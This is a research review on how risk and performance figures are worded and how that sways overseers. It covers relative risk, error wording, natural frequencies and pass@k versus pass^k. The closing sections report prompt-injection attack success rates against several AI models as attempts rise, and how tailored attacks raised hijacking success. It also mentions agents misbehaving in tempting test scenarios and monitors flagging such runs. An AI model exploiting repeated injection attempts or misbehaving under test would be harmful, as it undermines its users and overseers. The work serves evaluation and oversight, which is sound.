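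Later research found a similar pattern. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies of how the public reads differences between two risks. In 14 of 17 comparisons, people were more inclined to act when shown a relative reduction than when shown the two risks or the absolute difference between them. The other three comparisons found no statistically significant effect.

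*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* shows how much the description of a drug's benefit can change doctors' decisions. The researchers asked one group of family doctors whether, as a patient, they would take medication to cut their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years by 50%. Of 132 doctors, 68% said yes. They asked another group whether they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, and 18% of 136 said yes. A fall in risk from 2% to 1% fits both descriptions. In a second example, about a patient at higher risk, the figures were 86% and 16%.

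The first question gives a relative change in something bad, and the second gives two absolute levels of something good, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the swing. Only the second question gives the starting level, which a doctor needs to know whether the drug would prevent one death in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Ancker and colleagues found that people thought a good event, such as a vaccine working, was more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. This held in all 11 comparisons. For bad events, four comparisons found that people saw a greater chance of harm when they read about the harm directly, and four found no difference.

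The experiments show that people are inconsistent, but not that the absolute figure leads to better decisions. At least one group decided differently from how it would have with fuller information, and the experiments don't show which one. A doctor who thinks a one-point gain isn't worth ten years of pills could mistakenly prescribe them after seeing "50%", and "98% to 99%" could lead a doctor who thinks saving one patient in a hundred is plainly worthwhile to withhold them. Cochrane's reviewers also doubt that relative figures help people choose in line with their own values.

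A good argument against publishing the relative figure alone is that it prevents a fair comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose a new filter halves the share of harmful requests that an AI model answers dangerously, from 0.2% to 0.1%, and doubles the share of harmless requests that it refuses, from 5% to 10%. An overseer who reads only "halves" and "doubles" can't see that the filter blocks 50 harmless requests for each dangerous answer it prevents, if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. The filter might still be worth having, depending on how dangerous the answers are, but the overseer needs that ratio to decide.

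### Whether office protects the reader

Professional decision-makers might be harder to sway, because they have seen many reports and have to justify their choices. Cochrane found no studies of policymakers. Other researchers have tested people in public office, either after Cochrane's review or in earlier studies that it did not include.

In the medical journal *BMJ*, Fahey and colleagues asked members of health authorities how willing they were to fund two health programmes. The members saw the results as relative reductions, absolute reductions, the share of patients who stayed well, or the number needed to treat. For both programmes, they were most willing to pay when they saw the relative reduction. The difference was greater for mammography, where the outcome was rarer. That fits the arithmetic, since halving a 10% risk lowers it by five percentage points, while halving a 0.1% risk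 lowers it by 0.05. Reporting only relative changes will therefore exaggerate an AI developer's progress most on its rarest failures.

An experiment on Italian local politicians found a smaller effect. The researchers emailed 17,400 politicians and got 1,406 answers. Some read that 90% of school meals met national standards, some that 10% did not, and some read both figures. All then said how much they would change the school lunch fee to pay for improvements, on a scale from a 5% cut to a 10% rise. Those who read about the failures wanted an average rise of 4.5%, compared with 3.6% for those who read about the successes. Those who read both wanted 3.8%, close to the average for those who read only about the successes.

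The most recent test is also the closest to an overseer's work, because participants had a whole table of evidence to consider. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 local government employees in the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented programmes, such as free legal help for tenants facing eviction. A table described each programme in 15 ways, including its effect, its cost, how researchers had tested it and on how many people. Spohn and colleagues varied every entry at random to measure how much each one influenced participants' recommendations.

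In the eviction example, the invented city had an eviction rate of 6%. A programme with a large effect cut this rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is a 25% fall, or half a standard deviation across cities of that size. Participants were over ten percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with a large effect when the table gave the percentage change than when it gave percentage points or standard deviations. They could have converted between these units, because the instructions gave the starting rate and the standard deviation.

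By comparison, increasing the number of people in the evaluation from about 20 to about 5,000 raised the chance of a recommendation by only 3.2 points. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group raised it by 2.2 points, which could easily be random variation. Large effects even made participants trust the research itself more. These officials had the sample size in the table and largely ignored it, which is a reason to doubt that printing the number of attempts next to each rate in AI companies' reports would be enough.

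The participants reacted in much the same way whether they saw costs per person, total costs or ratios of costs to benefits. Seniority made no meaningful difference, though the survey was too small to settle many comparisons between groups. People who understood the evidence better seemed to pay more attention to the research method, but after Spohn and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, almost all such differences could have been due to chance.

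This survey is clearly limited because only 0.7% of the people emailed took part, only 2.5% of those held elected office, and no recommendation had any effect. In a regulator's office, a colleague might ask what the starting rate was, or a lawyer might insist on seeing the raw counts. These experiments don't show whether that happens or how much it helps.

Jurors also have to act on an expert's figures. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019), 155 people who had served on criminal juries read expert testimony about an invented defendant. When the expert gave only a category, "medium risk", the jurors greatly overestimated how likely the defendant was to be violent. But the format made no detectable difference to the sentence they chose or to whether they would release the defendant. With so few participants across several formats, the study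 could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that changing how people see a risk may not change what they do.

### Why it happens, and what helps

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. Briers and colleagues think people attend to the number and overlook the unit. That explains why reminding people of other units removed the effect, and a report can easily include such a reminder by giving a figure in two units. Making the neglected number more noticeable seems to help less. Ancker and colleagues found two experiments in which highlighting part of a figure, such as putting the denominator in bold red type, did not change how likely people thought the event was.

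Readers who see both a relative and an absolute figure can still be swayed more by the relative one. Benda and colleagues found that relative reductions influenced people more than absolute figures even when other statistics accompanied them. "Misbehaviour fell by half, from 2% to 1%" is better than "misbehaviour fell by half" because a careful reader can check it, but a hurried reader may still remember only "by half".

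If images of victims are the cause, a picture that also shows everyone who was unharmed should help. *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a study of online risk calculators, describes the problem as "imagining the numerator". Designers often illustrate a risk with rows of small human figures. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that differences look larger when a picture shows only the people affected than when it shows the whole group. In one experiment, pictures of the whole group also reduced the effect of changing the denominator. An AI company could show the whole set of scenarios as a grid of 100 squares, one for each scenario, with eight coloured in.

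When people had a figure such as "4 in 100", adding a picture of the whole group generally didn't change how large the chance seemed. Visual aids also made no difference to Batastini's jurors when they had numbers. Among the Italian politicians, a chart somewhat reduced the difference between the good and bad versions, but it also made them less willing to pay for improvements at all. The researchers thought the chart might have made it more obvious that most meals were already fine.

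A number is also hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer is high or low, and fewer still would know whether a 7% attack success rate is. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* argues that small numbers in particular need context, but that it may be impossible to choose a comparison that informs people without also persuading them. Adding comparisons has mixed results. Telling people the average risk in the population changed their view of their own risk in seven of the 15 comparisons that Ancker and colleagues found. A developer could also make a 7% attack success rate look good by comparing it with an older model's 20% rather than a rival's 1%.

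Replacing the number with a word is worse. Batastini's jurors made the largest errors when they had a category without a number. Ancker and colleagues found that people take the European Commission's official terms for the chance of side effects, such as "common", to mean higher chances than the official figures. A label such as OpenAI's "Medium" could also mislead overseers, though whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk would depend on the word.

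*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, recommends stating the group and the time period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" gives both, while "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" gives neither. For the invented office agent, that would mean writing "the agent misbehaved in 30 of 1,000 attempts, in situations written to tempt it". This gives careful readers the information they need, though it won't make anyone read more carefully.

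Other remedies make the arithmetic easier. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that people calculate better with rates that have the same denominator. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people work out differences more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". Readers can therefore see more easily that one rate is twice another when the two are written as "30 in 1,000" and "60 in 1,000" than as "1 in 33" and "1 in 17", though the "1 in X" versions may catch their attention.

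Counts help most when people need to work out how likely a flagged case is to be a bad one. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve misbehaviour, and a monitoring program flags 90% of those runs but also 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged runs are bad, though many people would guess that a flagged run is probably bad. In 1,000 runs, ten are bad, and the monitor flags nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless runs, so only nine of the 59 flagged runs are bad. Researchers call counts that follow one group through each step "natural frequencies". Cochrane's review found that people understood medical test results better as natural frequencies than as percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations.

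There is much less evidence about ranges of uncertainty, which some researchers want AI developers to attach to every score. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons of a single figure with a range. In five, the range made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and in the rest it made no difference. Benda and colleagues reviewed research on how people perceive and act on differences between two risks, and found no experiments on uncertainty. Health research therefore offers little evidence about how overseers will interpret overlapping intervals when they compare two models.

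## How people read numbers that describe an AI system

Someone who reads that an AI system is 80% accurate may trust it more, and may also follow its advice more often. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and call following the advice "reliance". One can rise without the other. A good user follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so more reliance isn't always better.

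Most experiments on how people respond to an AI system's stated performance study people who use the system, not overseers who decide whether others may use it. They still show how people interpret a percentage and act on it.

### Stated accuracy and reliance

In an early experiment, published in 2019, Yin and colleagues had people predict whether someone would want to see their date a second time. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes the results. People who saw no accuracy figure agreed with the AI in about 75% of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% didn't change this, and one of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to 80%.

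That is a small response to a stated accuracy of 95%. If an AI really is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a user who disagrees with it in 20 can catch at most five mistakes. The other 15 disagreements replace right answers with wrong ones, so the user gets at most 85 right and would do better by always following the AI. The stated figure also stopped mattering once people saw how the AI had actually performed. Overseers usually have to decide before they can see a model in everyday use, so a stated figure might influence them for longer.

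He and colleagues ran an experiment with 281 online participants, who approved or rejected ten loan applications and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. Some were also told that the system was 75% accurate, which made no detectable difference to how often they followed the advice. Those who were told got 55% of decisions right, compared with 54% for people who saw only the advice. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so both groups would have done better by always following it.

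The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot without advice, 20 people were right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If that explanation is correct, making the accuracy figure clearer won't help much, because people are misjudging their own accuracy rather than the system's.

### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 online participants to choose one of three AI systems for an organisation. Of the tasks in these studies, this is the closest to an overseer's job. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent about how it reached its answers, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate and not transparent. Half the participants read these accuracy rates, and the other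 half read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the more accurate systems by drawing attention to possible losses. Error rates can also make the proportional difference between systems larger, since 5% is a fifth of 25%, while 95% is only about a quarter more than 75%. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.23 times as high among people who read error rates, but the 95% interval ran from 0.88 to 1.72, so the study neither detected an effect on choices nor ruled out a fairly large one. The setting mattered more, with the odds of favouring accuracy nearly twice as high for a medical system as for one that screened job applicants.

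The wording did change how people rated the system they had chosen. Those who read accuracy rates scored its competence 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the wording explained only about 1% of the variation in trust.

Hunsicker and colleagues also told half the participants that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it, as many overseers must. These participants seemed to favour accuracy more, but the effect disappeared when the analysis left out people who hadn't registered the instruction, so the researchers declined to interpret it. They had already excluded 50 people who couldn't correctly recall what the system was for or whether they had read accuracy or error rates, which a real committee can't do with its readers. The task took about seven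 minutes and had no consequences for anyone.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, measured behaviour more directly. In their first experiment, 175 university students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. They only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40:60 mix of colours. The students then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. Before they started, they read one of three descriptions of the AI.

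| What students read about the AI's recommendations | Errors on the 40:60 pictures with the AI | Errors on the 40:60 pictures without it | Average guess at the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error protected students more than stressing accuracy did. The averages point that way, but the evidence for a difference between the two wordings is weak. Students who read "20% are wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the task with the AI. The reduction for students who read "80% are correct" was not quite significant, but that doesn't show that the first wording worked better. The researchers found no significant difference between the two wordings, and the published averages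 and spreads give the seven-point gap between them a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 19 points.

The AI's true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20% for the students. The guesses in the last column were closest to the true rate among students who read no figure, yet those students followed the bad advice most often. So an accurate belief about how often the system failed didn't help them notice when it was failing.

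Students who read "80% are correct" guessed a higher error rate than those who read "20% are wrong". The wide spread of their guesses would fit about eight of the 52 students having typed in 80. If so, those students remembered the number but forgot what it counted. An overseer who half-remembers "97%" from a long system card could make the same mistake, though a 97% failure rate would probably look wrong to anyone.

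A warning without a number also worked. In another experiment, with 198 online participants, half read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, compared with nearly 30% for the others. They also made fewer errors after the AI was taken away. But in a third experiment, people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

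These pictures were easy to judge by eye, so a cautious student could look again. An overseer who reads that a model misbehaves in 3% of attempts usually has nothing similar to check, so a warning might only make them uneasy.

Earlier research doesn't settle whether the wording matters. Hunsicker and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Kim and Song, people accepted more of an AI's advice when told it was 80% accurate than when told it had a 20% error rate. Vicente and Matute describe Kim and Song's research as finding no difference between the two wordings. In both accounts, people accepted the most advice when they had no performance figure. This may be the more useful finding for overseers, because it suggests that leaving out a safety result could reassure readers more than any flattering wording.

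### Explaining the number

A comparison with something familiar might help people who don't know what to make of "75% accurate". In a test of this idea by He and colleagues, 102 of the participants in their loan study read that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains. The real figures for all three were close to 75%.

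People who read the comparisons made worse decisions and didn't rely on the system more appropriately. They were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who read only the percentage. Their trust in the system was no different, so a loss of trust doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the comparisons made the risk of following the AI more vivid, which made people's own judgement seem safer than it was.

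People who knew the subject of their comparison well rated their understanding of the system higher, at 3.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, against 2.9 to 3.0 for those who barely knew it. But they relied on the system no more appropriately. The study had no objective test of understanding, so the improvement is only self-reported. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw several comparisons, but this wasn't enough to improve reliance either.

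Participants' comments show why familiar comparisons are risky. Of two participants who read the same 75% figure, one thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time, and the other considered French trains highly efficient. A developer that compares its model's reliability with a human professional's would face the same problem, since readers have their own opinions of accountants and doctors.

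Changing the form of the number has shown more promise. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 volunteers without medical training to judge whether 15 pictures of skin showed cancer. The AI was right about 12 of them. The study used the AI's confidence in each answer rather than its overall accuracy. Confidence is "calibrated" if, for example, about 72% of the answers given with 72% confidence are right.

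Volunteers were shown either no confidence figure, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated confidence expressed as a frequency. For an answer with 72% confidence, the frequency group read that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. People who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher, but only in the frequency group. In the two percentage groups, the AI's confidence made no detectable difference to whether they switched.

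The display changed the numbers as well as their form, so this is weaker evidence for frequencies than it looks. It squares the confidence, so an answer with 60% confidence becomes 36 benign samples and one with 95% confidence becomes about 90. A reader who looks mainly at the last count therefore sees a wider gap between doubtful and confident answers than a reader who sees 60% and 95%, which could explain the result. The evidence also comes from roughly 100 decisions by about a dozen people, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

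There was also no clear sign that frequencies protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong and a volunteer had disagreed with it, the volunteer switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and in 8 of 18 with no confidence figure. These are too few cases to show a difference in either direction. Volunteers who saw frequencies also didn't report understanding the AI's confidence any better. Across all the groups, people who described themselves as more familiar with statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But He and colleagues found no effect of skill with numbers, so it is unclear whether technical training makes readers more or less dependent on an AI.

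### What dashboard users say they understand

An overseer who reads about many models needs to know what each score summarises. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public website that grades 18 models on four kinds of risk. Users can switch between an average score, which covers several rewordings of each test question and a longer invented scenario based on it, and a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score for each question.

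Whether a report gives average or worst-case scores can greatly affect how an overseer compares two models. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average 72 out of 100, so an overseer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either. In the worst-case view, Gemma scores 50 and Llama 36.

The researchers asked 21 people to explore the website freely and then rate 13 statements about it. Seventeen agreed that they could tell whether a score was an average or a worst case, and fourteen agreed that they understood how this choice could change the interpretation of a ranking. Only ten agreed that they understood what the score did not represent. Twelve thought the website made clear that one overall score isn't enough to call a company safe.

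The survey measured only self-reported understanding, among people the researchers could easily recruit, and nobody checked whether the 17 were right. The other experiments give reason not to rely on such reports. People who saw confidence as frequencies responded to it more sensibly but didn't feel they understood it better. People who felt they understood the loan system better didn't use it any better. A simple test would be to show someone a page of scores, ask which view it is, and then ask which of two models they would restrict. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their results are evidence of perceived clarity, not performance.

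### A test with real overseers

None of these experiments tested whether regulators, board members or safety staff would release a model after reading its system card. The studies of clinicians and politicians suggest that the form of a number can influence professionals too, but those people weren't judging AI. A randomised experiment could test overseers directly by giving each group a different report of the same test log and comparing their release decisions.

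The invented office agent would do for the log. Researchers would write one system card for it in several versions that differ only in how they report the misbehaviour:

- 3% of attempts
- 8% of scenarios
- 30 incidents in 1,000 attempts
- a fall by half, from 6% to 3% of attempts
- all of these figures, with a description of the eight scenarios where the agent misbehaved

Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and decide whether to release the agent, release it with restrictions, ask for more tests or refuse. The result should appear among others in a long document, as it would in real life. In several of the experiments above, the result was on or next to the screen where people made their choice, where it was hard to miss. Questions about trust and understanding should come after the decision, because they would prompt people to look at the number again.

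With a single log, researchers could show that the format changes decisions, but not which format is better. For that, they would need a second log from a clearly worse agent, such as one that misbehaves in 15% of attempts and 40% of scenarios. Suppose reporting incidents cuts approval of the better agent from 70% to 50%, and of the worse agent from 40% to 20%. Readers have become more cautious but no better at telling the agents apart, because the gap in approval is still 30 points. A good format would widen that gap. Researchers could also simulate what each agent does after release and pay participants according to the results, so that careless decisions cost them money.

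Finding enough participants would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% approval, researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 2,000 for five versions of one log. There may not be that many people whose job involves reading system cards. Detecting a 20-point difference would take only about 90 people per version, but a smaller effect could still matter when the decision concerns a model with millions of users. Researchers could recruit fewer people by comparing two formats instead of five, or by asking each person to judge several invented agents, provided the analysis doesn't treat one person's ten decisions as if they came from ten people.

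Overseers also rarely decide alone, so some participants should work in small groups that can ask the developer for more information, and the researchers should record their questions. If groups that read "3% of attempts" regularly ask how many scenarios those failures came from, the choice of format matters less than the experiments on individuals suggest. If hardly any group asks, the report needs to include the number of scenarios from the start.

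## One attempt or many: pass@1, pass@k, pass^k and attack success

An AI model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Testers therefore run each task several times and must decide how to combine the results. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Each is an average over the tasks in a test, and all three are equal when k is one.

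With more attempts, pass@k and pass^k can end up very far apart. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), but solved 10.93% all 20 times (pass^20). A company could truthfully report any of these figures as the main result.

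### Working out the measures from one set of runs

Pass@k came first, in research on models that write computer code. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They pointed out that the 2019 method is noisy, since one lucky program can turn a failed problem into a solved one, so they generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and estimated pass@k from all 200.

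Their formula comes from counting. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) of those picks contain only failures. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, wanted a measure of reliability, since an agent that helps one customer and fails the next with the same request isn't much use to a shop. They counted the picks that contain only successes:

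pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

When k = 1, both formulas give c ÷ n, the plain success rate. Testers apply either formula to each task and average the results.

For example, if a model succeeds in two of four attempts, those attempts form six possible pairs. Five pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Only one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%.

Calculating pass@2 and pass^2 from a 50% success rate, as if tossing a coin, gives 75% and 25%, but this shortcut allows the same attempt to be picked twice, so a single success can count as two in a row. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut overstates pass^k on average. It understates pass@k for the same reason. Li and colleagues used it for their pass^20 figures, so a task that Qwen solved 19 times out of 20 added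 about a third of a success to its score, when it should have added nothing.

The counting formulas are unbiased, which means they give the right answer on average over many repeats of the test, but a single result can be far off. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, which gives a pass^8 of 2.2% and a pass@8 of 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its real chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%. With one more success in the ten attempts, the estimate would have been 20%, and with two more it would have been 100%. These estimates average 16.8% over many repeats, whereas the shortcut would average about 29%. Still, a pass^8 from only ten attempts is unreliable. Testers need many more attempts than k, as Chen and colleagues had.

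Pass@k also depends on counting the right thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a mistake in which the formula treats each check on a program as a separate attempt. Suppose one agent submits a program that passes four of its ten checks, and another submits a program that passes two of five. The formula gives them pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, respectively, even though each agent made only one attempt and neither program worked.

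### Why pass@1 can't be converted into the others

If a model succeeds half the time on every task, its pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, both are 50%. Its pass@1 is 50% in either case.

The same pass@1 is compatible with a wide range of values for pass@k and pass^k. Pass^k is lowest and pass@k highest when every task is equally hard for the model. With a pass@1 of 61%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 1.9% to 61%. To narrow the range, a reader needs to know how the successes are spread across tasks. A list of how many attempts succeeded on each task would be enough to work out all three measures, for any k up to the number of attempts.

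Anthropic's guide for engineers has a simpler picture, in which pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to zero by the tenth attempt, but this happens only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on nearly every task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data in several stages, GPT-6-astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3 on one group of tasks, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. GLM-5.3-Flash was much less consistent on another group, solving 54% of the tasks at least once but only 31% all three times.

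The original τ-bench results fall between these extremes. Yao and colleagues gave each agent tools for looking up and changing a shop's or airline's records. A second model played a customer, and a program checked whether the final records were correct. The customer wanted the same thing in every run of a task but could phrase it differently, so repeated runs tested whether an agent could cope with ordinary variation in conversation. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

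Yao and colleagues presented the drop as evidence of inconsistency, but GPT-4o must have been dependable on a fair number of the tasks to keep its pass^8 near 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 1.9%. A shop that knew which tasks the agent handled dependably could have given it those and kept the rest for its staff.

Among more recent models, pass@1 can hide large differences in consistency. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and Kimi-K3 had 57.4%, a gap of nine percentage points. At pass^20, Opus 5 had 47.5% and Kimi-K3 had 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. A buyer who saw only pass@1 might reasonably choose the cheaper model without learning that Opus 5 was far more consistent.

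According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only pass@1, from a single run of each task, and rarely state how many runs they used. A single run of each task can't show a buyer whether an agent succeeds consistently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, is a better model for reports because it gives pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3 side by side. Scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

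### Attack success after many attempts

Security testers use the same arithmetic but count the attacker's successes, which are the model's failures. An attack success rate "within ten attempts" is therefore a pass@10 for the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100.

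If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 38.2% of the time within ten attempts and 99.2% within 100. The figure for ten is fairly close to the measured rate, but the figure for 100 is far too high. Other published results also fall short of what independence would give. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five kinds of attack on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times each. For models released in 2026, Anthropic published rates for one and 15 attempts on a newer benchmark, IPI.

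| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If all attempts had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's ART benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's ART benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
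| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. A failed first attempt suggests that the situation is a hard one, so the second attempt is less likely than average to succeed. Milletarì and Kundu derive this for tasks in general. Two attempts at the same randomly chosen task are correlated even if the model's runs don't influence each other, and the correlation is stronger when the tasks differ more in difficulty.

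The Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly match what we would see if attacks never worked in 37% of the situations and worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If that pattern is right, a thousand attempts would get an attacker no further than a hundred. But three figures are too few to establish it, and if attacks rarely work in the resistant situations rather than never, the success rate would keep climbing with more attempts. An overseer who needs to know the success rate within a thousand attempts should ask for a test with that many.

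Attempts can also depend on each other because the attacker learns. Anthropic uses an automated attacker called Shade, which refines its attacks between attempts. Its later attempts should be better than its first, so the success rate would rise faster than independence predicts. Preparation before the first attempt can also raise the rate. In one set of office tasks, the strongest existing attack worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks aimed at that model, the rate was 81%. Both rates are for single attempts, so k doesn't reflect how much work went into the attack.

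Even a specialist reader can attach these figures to the wrong test. VentureBeat presented the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as the results of Shade's attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Anthropic's published coding results were much lower. When the model used extended thinking (working through a problem at length before it acts), the attack success rate was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. A company that relied on VentureBeat's article to choose a coding agent would have greatly overestimated the risk.

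### Comparing Claude models over time

The 63.0% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is for an attacker with 100 attempts, while the 2.0% for Opus 5, released in July 2026, is for an attacker with 15. An overseer who misses this difference might think attacks had become 30 times less likely to succeed. With 15 attempts, Opus 4.5's rate on the older benchmark would have been between 33.6% and 63.0%, and about 43% if the simple pattern above holds.

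Anthropic also replaced ART with a new benchmark, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases and ART no longer distinguished between them. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Its makers selected the attacks because they had worked on several models.

The same model can score very differently on different tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the public competition that the new benchmark builds on, and found that 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, about a ninth of its 4.7% on ART. This 0.5% is not comparable with Opus 5's 0.2%. The competition counted every attempt, including poor ones, while the benchmark uses only selected attacks, so attacks might have succeeded more often against Opus 4.5 on the benchmark than in the competition.

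A fair comparison needs the same attacks and the same k. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark, where the attack success rate was 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% within 15. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, so it cut the attacker's chances by about 60%, which is a real improvement but far less than a factor of 30. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* used the 5.5% and 2.0% figures for its comparison on the Gray Swan test.

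Changing the test can also make progress look like decline. In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. Against the next model, Opus 4.6, attackers reached the success rate VentureBeat reported, 78.6% within 200 attempts. The model may have become easier to attack, but the attacks are at least as likely to have improved. Running the new attacks on Opus 4.5 would settle the question.

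Even on a single benchmark, the gap between two companies' models depends on k. With one attempt, an attacker was about 15 times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Anthropic's Opus 5, but within 15 attempts, the attacker was ten times as likely to succeed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public can use them, possibly with safeguards. Any advantage from this difference should go to the rivals, so it doesn't explain Opus 5's lead.

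### Whether pass@k measures capability

Researchers who train models to reason often use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, and *AGPO* reports that this use is widespread in recent research. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a test of whether any of a model's possible outputs contains a correct line of reasoning.

There is some evidence that these occasional successes matter. Milletarì and Kundu compared the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B with a version further trained on business tasks. The training raised pass@1 from about 52% to 61%, but at pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. An overseer who looked only at the original model's pass@1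 would have underestimated what it could do after some extra training.

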